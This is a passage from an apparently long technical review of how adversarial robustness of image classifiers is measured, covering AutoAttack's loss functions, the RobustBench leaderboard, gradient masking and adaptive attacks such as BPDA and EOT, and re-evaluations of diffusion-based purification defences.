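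The margin loss avoids the rounding, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein divided the margin by another difference between scores to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss ("logits" is the usual name for the raw scores):

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the correct class's score and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. After multiplication by ten it is −20/40, which is still −0.5. It lies between −1 and 0 while the answer is right and becomes positive when the answer is wrong. The second-highest score wouldn't work in the denominator, because the loss would then equal −1 for every correctly classified image and give the attack nothing to climb.

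A CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues shows how much an attack's result can depend on its loss function. The model correctly classified 81.30% of the 10,000 unaltered test images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 79.67%, causing only 163 additional errors. Using a targeted version of the DLR loss instead reduced accuracy to 41.16%, causing 4,014 additional errors.

To check that scale was the cause, Croce and Hein ran ordinary PGD with cross-entropy on the same model after dividing its scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores alone made the attack far more effective. Atzmon and colleagues had published a figure of 43.17%, so they evidently had not relied on an attack that failed this way. But another team that checked the model only with cross-entropy would have concluded that it was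 almost immune.

### Nine target classes

AutoAttack runs the DLR attack once for each of nine chosen wrong classes. The loss for a target class t is

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

With "frog" as the target, the cat picture has a loss of −(5 − 1)/(5 − 0) = −0.8. The denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores because "frog" is the third-highest class here, so the original denominator would have fixed the loss at −1.

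The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes, as in MultiTargeted, but on ImageNet they are only nine of 999. Croce and Hein compared this attack with the untargeted DLR attack on 36 models for datasets other than MNIST, and accuracy was lower under the targeted attack for 35 of them. The targeted attack also used more computation, with nine runs against five, but four extra runs are unlikely to account for the largest differences. On Kim and Wang's model, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one.

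The cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack stays untargeted, partly because it was the most effective one against defences with random components.

### FAB, Square Attack and the worst case

FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and succeeds if that change fits the budget. At each step it treats the boundary between two classes as flat. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every class's score, which is practical with ten classes but takes too much computation with a thousand, so AutoAttack also uses a targeted version with nine classes for FAB. FAB uses the gradients of the scores themselves, so it can succeed on some models with gradient masking, a property that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust.

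Square Attack, the random search that once led the MNIST challenge's white-box table, uses no gradients at all.

The last column of this table gives each attack's largest gap, in points, to the best of the four attacks on the same model, calculated from Croce and Hein's results for 49 models.

| Attack | Computation per image | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 89.5 |
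| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 11.9 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries | 88.5 |

(Their text puts Square Attack's largest shortfall at 70 points, apparently because it leaves out three models in the appendix.)

Even the most dependable attack, targeted DLR, trailed Square Attack by almost 12 points on the model by Xiao and colleagues. Together, the four attacks reduced that model's accuracy to 18.50%. The software saves time by running the attacks in sequence and giving each one only the images that earlier attacks failed to break. An image still counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

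### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from papers at recent machine-learning and computer-vision conferences. They used the original weights when available and otherwise retrained the models with the published code. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported for all but one model. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

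The exception was a model by Qin and colleagues, who had reported 52.81% robust accuracy, slightly lower than the 52.84% measured with AutoAttack. They had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, or 36,000 steps per image, about 19 times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack takes.

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the component closest to what most papers had used, gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers did on only 21 of the 49 models. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss did so on 45. Most of the improvement therefore came from the loss and the choice of target classes and less from the automatic step size.

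The new scores also changed the order of the models. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, a model by Zhang and Xu ranked first by published score, one by Carmon and colleagues third, and the older adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues 17th. Under AutoAttack, Carmon and colleagues' model ranked first, Mądry and colleagues' 10th and Zhang and Xu's 17th.

| Robust accuracy | Zhang and Xu | Carmon and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues |
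|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 68.7% | 62.5% | 47.04% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 71.40% | 61.74% | 44.75% |
| Auto-PGD, untargeted DLR | 49.40% | 60.64% | 46.03% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 37.54% | 59.54% | 44.28% |
| All of AutoAttack | 36.45% | 59.53% | 44.04% |

Zhang and Xu's model would have kept its lead under the cross-entropy attack, even though all three models faced the same attack. Changing the loss put it behind Carmon and colleagues' model, and adding target classes put it behind Mądry and colleagues' model as well. The other two models' results barely changed.

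Zhang and Xu's published score was 32.25 points above the AutoAttack result, and Carmon and colleagues' was 2.97 points above. Zhang and Xu's training method led by 6.2 points in the published scores but trailed by 23.08 points under AutoAttack, so anyone choosing between the two from the published scores would have picked the weaker one.

### RobustBench and its rules

A single re-evaluation goes out of date as new defences appear. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard, developed from a list of AutoAttack results, that keeps applying AutoAttack to new models. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on researchers to submit attacks on each other's defences, and too few did. RobustBench instead gives every model a baseline test, which further attacks can supplement.

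The tests are white-box and untargeted. CIFAR-10 has separate rankings for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and ImageNet uses one of 4/255. Croce and colleagues took these budgets from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that an image's correct label should stay the same. A defence can rank differently at other budgets. Further tables cover common corruptions such as fog, which involve no attacker. The score in these tables is an average over corruption types and severities.

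Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The gradients must not be zero in general. If a model rounds its pixel values to a few levels, for example, most small changes have no effect on the output, and gradient attacks have nothing to follow. Attacks without gradients are weaker, and attacks that work around the rounding have to suit the particular defence.
- The model must have no random components. If its answers vary between runs, robust accuracy needs a different definition, and the randomness also adds noise to the gradients, which weakens standard attacks.
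- The model must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very expensive or impractical, and attackers usually need a loss designed for the defence.

These conditions exclude some defences that may be robust, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard. They considered a reliable score more important than accepting every kind of defence, and promised to relax the conditions if standard tests for the excluded kinds became available.

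A new entry also needs a public paper and the model's weights, which its developers may share privately. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list the developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if the developers never share the weights.

### Warning flags and the best known accuracy

AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples even on models that meet all three conditions, so the software checks for a warning sign described by Carlini and colleagues, a black-box attack that works better than white-box ones. It flags a model if the black-box Square Attack lowers accuracy to more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks left. Xiao and colleagues' model prompted this rule. When Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, the model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The software also flags models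 that seem to break one of the three conditions.

The main CIFAR-10 table on RobustBench lists 98 defended models, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure that AutoAttack and any additional attacks have produced. The table ranks models by best known robust accuracy. The two figures differ for 16 models. For 11 of these, the difference is at most 0.13 points, mostly because the developers had also run MultiTargeted. For the other five, the best known figure is between 0.37 and 11.10 points lower than the AutoAttack figure.

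Three of those five came from adding a component to a model already on the leaderboard. The RobustBench table for CIFAR-100 has another example. The MeanSparse component suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Added component | Original model, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
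|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, each added component seemed to make its model more robust. But each extended model was less accurate than the original under attacks that took the component into account or used adversarial examples built on the original model. The CIFAR-10 table flags the neural ODE model but neither of the MeanSparse models, so an entry without a flag may still have an inflated AutoAttack score. The flag is listed as "unknown" for 31 older entries.

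The top-ranked model can therefore depend on which column a reader uses. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) sorted the models by the AutoAttack column and named the larger MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%, but it ranks second by best known accuracy.

The second column is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for most entries it equals the AutoAttack result, perhaps only because nobody has published a stronger attack. For a few models, a mathematical proof also supplies a lower bound. One CIFAR-10 entry has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the attack missed adversarial examples on at most 0.40% of the images. In the 2020 re-evaluation, an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% scored 93.96% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack was very accurate on both models, but their developers had trained them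 specifically to make such proofs possible, so it may be less accurate on others.

### The model collection

RobustBench also distributes the weights of most of its models in a library called the Model Zoo, which lets researchers load a model with two lines of code. Before the Model Zoo, even models with public weights took time to compare because their developers had used different architectures and prepared the images differently.

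The library is as useful for ranking attacks as for ranking defences. Researchers used to test new attacks mainly on the models of Mądry and colleagues and one other team. By the time Croce and colleagues wrote, the two best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model differed by 0.03 percentage points, or three images. Some attacks may also have suited those few models unusually well.

The collection also made it easy to study differences that an overall score doesn't show. Croce and colleagues found that the ℓ∞ models' robust accuracy varied widely between classes and was especially low for deer. Models with higher overall robust accuracy generally had smaller relative differences between classes.

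### Current standings

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues leads with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. On ImageNet, a network trained with the MIMIR method ranks first at 59.68%, followed by a network by Liu and colleagues at 59.56%, according to Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, which copies the project's own model list.

| Dataset and budget | Best in the 2020 re-evaluation | Current leader | Rise in points |
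|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 59.53% | 73.71% | 14.18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 72.91% | 84.97% | 12.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.42% | 42.66% | 14.24 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 27.6% | 59.68% | 32.08 |

The ImageNet figure overstates the progress because the re-evaluation included only one ImageNet model for this budget and tested it on 1,000 images. The best 2020 model in the project's list scores 38.14%, which makes the rise about 21.5 points. The CIFAR-10 gain also depends on the starting date, since a model from October 2020 had already reached 65.87% and the record has risen by only 7.84 points since then. A March 2021 model raised it to 66.56%, which stood until two models reached 70.69% and 71.07% in 2023. The current leader was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, so its score doesn't reflect the training method alone.

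Carmon and colleagues' model, the best in the 2020 re-evaluation, is now 36th. Mądry and colleagues' model is 79th, Atzmon and colleagues' is 86th, and Zhang and Xu's is 89th.

These gains in robust accuracy don't show how much accuracy a defence loses on unaltered images, which RobustBench lists but does not use for ranking. Bunzel calculated that the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models average 87.49% on such images, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, the defended models are 7.59 points less accurate on average, or 7.92 points when the comparison includes only exact matches.

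The leaderboard seems to have had little recent maintenance. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, listed the project's last code change as 31 March 2025 and its latest release as 11 April 2025. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 98 defended models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, the newest from 2024.

Researchers have published higher scores outside the leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a final stage to existing models that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. With this stage, Bartoldson and colleagues' model reached 76.4% on CIFAR-10, and an ImageNet model reached 60.6%. The stage makes abrupt changes that mislead gradient attacks, so Wang attacked smoother stand-ins for the model, tried the resulting examples on the real one and added Square Attack. Under this protocol the unmodified CIFAR-10 model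 scored 74.1%, compared with 73.71% on the leaderboard, so the protocol was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on that model. The 76.4% should therefore be compared with 74.1%, and even that gain depends on the stand-ins being good enough to expose the new stage's weaknesses.

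## When does a standard attack misjudge a defence?

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, so they work only if a model's gradients lead towards adversarial examples. Gradient masking breaks that link but leaves the adversarial examples where they were. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, traced it to three features of a defence's design:

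- Non-differentiable operations, such as rounding the pixel values.
- Randomness. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, the gradient from one run describes only that run.
- Long loops. If a defence passes an image through a network many times, the gradient is a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 to almost 14,000. Neither is much use to an attacker.

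A defence can mask its gradients by accident. Tramèr and colleagues found one that processed its scores with log(exp(y)). In exact arithmetic this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. When they removed the step, they were able to break the defence.

### BPDA and expectation over transformation

Athalye and colleagues attacked non-differentiable defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to get its output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function had replaced the non-differentiable part. Many defences clean an image with a function g before a classifier f sorts it, and g changes the image only slightly. The replacement can then be the function that changes nothing, which gives

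∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

The invented two-pixel picture is again (0.50, 0.20), with the margin m = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.75 and a budget of 0.10. Suppose a defence first rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth. The true gradient is then zero, so PGD never moves. BPDA instead uses the gradient of the classifier without the rounding. One step of 0.06 gives (0.44, 0.26), which the defence rounds to (0.4, 0.3). The margin there is −0.15, so the answer is wrong. The same attack needed two steps without the rounding, so here the defence has made the classifier easier to fool.

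BPDA uses the smooth function only to compute the gradient and still computes the output with the real one. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function for both, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. Because BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, the attack often needs more iterations.

For random defences, they used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs. If t is a random transformation of the image,

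∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · (∇f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇f(tₙ(x))).

A change that fools the model under one random draw may fail under the next. Averaging over n draws at each step of the attack favours changes that work under most draws, but takes n times as much computation. Against a defence that randomly switches off neurons, averaging over 10 draws was enough to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%.

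BPDA can also bypass a long loop. Alternatively, the attacker can search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, which avoids differentiating through it.

### Nine defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. There were nine, and seven of them relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. These are four of the six:

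| Defence | Source of masking | Accuracy as published | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Non-differentiable input code | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, ImageNet | Non-differentiable and partly random steps | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Long loop | 46% | 9% |

The developers of the resizing defence had considered an attack over a larger set of random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". EOT needed only a sample of those choices. The PixelDefend result agrees with the one Uesato and colleagues reached without using the model's gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the published scores of the two defences that did not mask their gradients, both of which used adversarial training.

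Defenders responded by testing against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. They reported every defence they had picked, so they did not select for successful attacks. But they did not pick the defences at random, so their results can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general.

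Most of the thirteen papers already contained an adaptive attack, but it was often too weak because the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Roth and colleagues, for instance, proposed a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects the image if its class scores shift unusually. They tested it with PGD and EOT, a sensible choice for a randomised defence, and reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

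Tramèr and colleagues noticed that PGD pushes a model to abnormally high confidence in the wrong class, while minimum-norm attacks stop so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the answer. The detector catches both. They instead took an unaltered image x_t from another class and altered x until its raw scores z matched:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖².

The altered images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. When the attack applied expectation over transformation (EOT) to this new objective, the detector caught none. EOT had failed earlier because it averaged the gradient of the wrong loss.

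Other evaluations among the thirteen used too few steps or combined so many loss terms that the optimisation stalled. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences with existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers.

### k-Winners-Take-All under nine protocols

One of the thirteen defences was k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA), used in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, on which AutoAttack's components had disagreed widely. In each layer of the network, k-WTA keeps the k largest values, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. Xiao and colleagues designed it to make the gradients useless.

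| Evaluation at about 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| As published | 52.4% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, one run | 20.44% |
| All of AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |
| PGD with gradients averaged over nearby points | 0.16% |

The last figure comes from Tramèr and colleagues, and the others come from Croce and Hein and from Croce and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues give the published accuracy as 50.0%, so they may not have tested the same weights as the other two teams.

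A tiny change to the image alters which values are among the largest, and this makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, within a change of 0.1%. The gradient describes only the stretch where the image lies. FAB uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, which probably explains why it found no adversarial examples.

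To see past the jumps, they averaged the gradient over a neighbourhood. At every step they drew 10,000 random changes δ with a standard deviation of 8/255 and moved in the direction of

the sum over all δ of [∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ)].

The calculation is the same as in EOT, except that the model is not random and the attacker supplies the noise. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%. An adversarially trained network without k-WTA typically keeps more than 40% accuracy at this budget, so adding k-WTA had cancelled the benefit of adversarial training.

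Part of the gap between 18.50% and 0.16% comes from extra computation. The averaging attack used two million gradients per image, about a thousand times as many as AutoAttack. Thirty restarts of Square Attack, which requires no knowledge of k-WTA, had already closed most of the gap.

### Adapting the attack or restricting the models

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Croce and colleagues, who built RobustBench, accept that some defences need attacks made by hand, but argue that a standard attack is accurate for most models if the leaderboard excludes those with zero gradients, randomness or an optimisation loop. They think the excluded kinds of defence mostly make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. They make an exception for defences with proofs, and describe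 AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how far to trust a score before anyone has attacked the model by hand.

Results on randomised defences give some support for using automated attacks. Croce and Hein adapted AutoAttack to these defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step, and ran it in nine tests. Accuracy was lower than the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. One model's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 9.92% without anyone studying how the model worked.

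A later random defence shows how much such a test can miss. "Ensemble everything everywhere" makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of the network. Its combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the layers' scores and takes the third-highest score for each class. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, added one change at a time to PGD and measured accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images:

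| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Examples built on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% |

Removing CrossMax from the copy had the largest effect, and it required someone to suspect that CrossMax was masking the gradients. The other changes are routine. The team, which included Croce, Hein, Carlini and Tramèr, concluded that running AutoAttack alone is not enough for such a defence. They also wrote that breaking a defence now mostly means applying known techniques rigorously.

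Adaptive attacks can also make a defence look weaker than it is. The first version of the evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's changes from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. In the corrected PGD attack, one script saves the altered images and a separate script tests them, much as the organisers of the MNIST challenge had checked submitted files.

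### Defences that adapt at test time

Some defences run an optimisation each time they classify an image, either to clean the image or to adjust the network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-evaluated nine and found that the published accuracy was too high for all of them. Here are five, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the accuracy of the underlying network for comparison:

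| Defence | As published | Re-evaluated | Underlying network alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Kang and colleagues | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

Four of the nine defences, including those by Wu et al., Mao et al. and Kang et al., made a robust network weaker. The method by Yoon et al. added 33.7 points to an ordinary network, but adversarial training adds more and doesn't slow the classifier down.

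Kang and colleagues tested their defence, which adds a neural ODE block, on adversarial examples that AutoAttack built against the underlying network. This approach may get around a masked gradient, but AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. It usually fails on a robust network, so most of the test images were unaltered. In the re-evaluation, the defence had 60.9% accuracy on this test and 52.2% on examples from Auto-PGD, which kept raising the loss whether or not the examples fooled the underlying network.

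Eight of the nine re-evaluations used Auto-PGD, which is part of AutoAttack, but the team needed eight different combinations of Auto-PGD, BPDA, EOT, transfer and label-only search to cover the nine defences. The components were standard, but choosing among them required understanding each defence.

### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images in many small steps. A purification defence adds enough noise to an incoming image to mask an adversarial change, removes the noise with the diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The defence is random and loops through many steps, and researchers were still revising its scores in 2026.

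BPDA is a poor fit for diffusion-based purifiers because it approximates the purifier as a function that changes nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared what different purifiers do to unaltered images. JPEG compression and simple filters left the images almost the same, so the approximation is good for them, but diffusion models visibly changed the images' structure. AutoAttack's version for random models is not dependable against diffusion-based purifiers either. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) found that it was sometimes weaker than the ordinary version.

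Computing the exact gradient in the usual way requires keeping every step of the purification loop in memory. Nie and colleagues, who introduced the purifier DiffPure in 2022, approximated the gradient with the adjoint method and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the RobustBench record was 66.56%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the approximation because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) processed the loop in segments and reported 46.88% robust accuracy for a purifier of the same type. *ADBM* (2024) argued that earlier tests had either missed part of the gradient or used too few attack steps or random samples.

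Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient through the purifier by saving only the image after each step and recomputing the steps one at a time, in reverse order. Their attack reduced the purifier's accuracy to 42.75%, which would put it below Mądry and colleagues' 2017 model if the two protocols matched.

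A random defence needs a scoring rule, because the rule can change whether an attack counts as successful. Suppose a classifier picks the wrong class in 20% of runs on an altered image after a random purifier has processed it. A single test will probably count the image as robust. If the attack needs only one failure in ten runs, it succeeds with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the classifier averages its scores over 50 runs, the image will usually count as robust.

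Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) use the strict rule in *DiffBreak* because a spammer can resubmit a message until it gets through. They also found errors in every earlier implementation of the exact gradient. In some, rounding made the backward pass use different time steps from the forward pass. With corrected gradients and the strict rule, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. Du and colleagues average over 50 runs and warn that stopping at the first random failure overstates an attack's strength. The two rules suit different threat models, so the 17.19% and 42.75% figures don't contradict each other.

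When Du and colleagues averaged over 50 purifications instead of using one, accuracy fell from 45.69% to 42.75% under their own attack but rose from 55.49% to 61.57% under their rerun of DiffAttack. Many of DiffAttack's successes had evidently depended on a favourable random draw.

Researchers disagree about EOT in this setting. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all runs can produce a misleading direction, so they attack selected runs instead. Kassis and colleagues found that attacks with such refinements were weaker than ordinary gradient attacks that used correct gradients and up to 128 samples.

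Kassis and colleagues found that some robustness to norm-bounded attacks remains when the classifier takes a majority vote over several purified copies. When they instead used an attack that makes smooth changes across many pixels, robustness fell close to 0%. *TARO* (2026) also measured 0.0% robustness for two standard purifiers under this attack, and reports that newer purifiers are more robust. Because the attack limits perceptual change rather than a norm, these results should be ranked separately from those for norm-bounded attacks.

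### A highly ranked model inside the restrictions

Meeting RobustBench's conditions doesn't guarantee an accurate score. The MeanSparse component, for example, seemed to improve several leading models until further attacks reversed the gains. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes inserting it before each activation function of an already trained network. According to RobustBench, Auto-PGD with BPDA exposed the problem.

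The leaderboard's warning flag had stayed off, as it does whenever Square Attack misses the same examples as the gradient attacks.

For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the correction was 2.18 points, compared with about 50 for "Ensemble everything everywhere". For models that meet the conditions, this result and the tiny or absent corrections for most other models on the leaderboard support Croce and colleagues' claim that AutoAttack is usually close. But those other corrections may also be small or absent because so few of the models have been attacked by hand. AutoAttack also overestimated k-WTA's robustness by about 18 points, even though k-WTA met all three conditions.

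### Training against the test attack

Adversarial training lowers a model's loss at the points that a particular attack finds. The loss can fall because the model classifies the whole permitted region correctly, or because its gradients have changed so that the attack ends up at harmless points. If developers measure robustness with the attack they trained against, either change raises the score.

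Thermometer encoding is a clear case. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Its developers wrote an attack for such inputs, called LS-PGA, trained a network against it and measured 80% accuracy under the same attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, then ran BPDA with a smooth version of the encoding and measured 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so training against the weaker attack had produced a less robust model despite its much higher reported accuracy. The original results hinted at the problem, because examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, lower than under the supposedly stronger white-box attack.

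Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in several of the thirteen defences, which were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training alone. According to the survey *Auto-ART* (2026), Li and colleagues found gradient masking even in models trained with TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

Developers can overfit to AutoAttack without training on it if they use it to choose between versions of a defence. Suppose a team has two versions with true robust accuracies of 61% and 60%, and AutoAttack overestimates these by 1 and 5 points. The team measures 62% and 65% and publishes the second version, which is actually less robust. The more versions the team tries, the more likely it is to pick one whose robustness AutoAttack overestimates. Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks on RobustBench models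 partly for this reason. Athalye and colleagues recommend running an adaptive attack after the design is final, and compare this to evaluating a model on test data that was not used to develop it.

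## How much do tuning, compute and code change a ranking?

Most published evaluations are simpler than a purpose-built adaptive attack. Researchers test a model with something like "PGD-100" (PGD with 100 iterations) and compare the result with figures from other papers. The label doesn't specify the loss, the step size or whose code was used, and it gives only a rough idea of the computation. Settings, computation and code can each change a score enough to reorder models or attacks.

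### One attack name, several settings

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with ordinary PGD. The version of ordinary PGD that most often did best left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.42% with the margin loss. Both runs used 100 iterations and five restarts, so a paper could call either one PGD-100. The best step size also varied between models, so any single choice would have tested some models harder than others.

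Settings can also change which defence comes first. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, proposed a training method called LLR, which penalises a network if its loss bends sharply near the training images. They compared it with three earlier methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the same architecture for all four:

| Training method | Weak 20-step attack | Stronger untargeted attack | Every wrong class in turn |
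|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| LLR | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 49.41% | 47.69% | 45.51% |

Adversarial training ranked first under the first two attacks but third under the last one, so an evaluation that stopped at the stronger untargeted attack would have put the wrong defence first. Adversarial training lost 8.15 points between the weakest and the strongest attack, while LLR lost 3.63.

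### Counting passes instead of iterations

The 52.81% in the table is the published score, which AutoAttack did not lower, as it gave 52.84%. Qin and colleagues used 180 restarts, 20 for each of the nine wrong classes.

How much more computation they used depends on the unit. An iteration of PGD or Auto-PGD takes one forward and one backward pass. An iteration of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), and each restart adds three forward passes for a final search. Square Attack needs one forward pass per query and no backward passes. For an image that withstands everything, the totals are:

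| Attack | Iterations or queries | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Targeted FAB | 900 | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| All of AutoAttack | – | 7,827 | 1,900 |
| PGD, 180 restarts of 200 steps | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |

Qin and colleagues' attack used about 19 times as many gradient steps as AutoAttack, but only 7.4 times as many passes (72,000 against 9,727). Counting gradient steps leaves out Square Attack, which accounts for more than half of AutoAttack's passes.

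Most of the extra computation was unnecessary on this model. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss alone reached 52.85% with 1,800 passes. The other attack used 40 times as many passes and broke four more images.

Passes are a fairer unit than iterations because one iteration can run the network a different number of times in different attacks. But a backward pass takes more compute than a forward pass. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which compares attacks on language models, counts a backward pass as about twice the compute of a forward one and adds up the total in floating-point operations. At that ratio, Qin and colleagues' attack used 9.3 times as much compute as AutoAttack. A total in floating-point operations can also include other networks that an attack runs, such as a second language model that writes the prompts.

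Even two forward passes through the same network can require different amounts of computation. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that much of the computation in an iterative attack is redundant from one step to the next. An attack that reused earlier results for some layers would compute only part of a pass.

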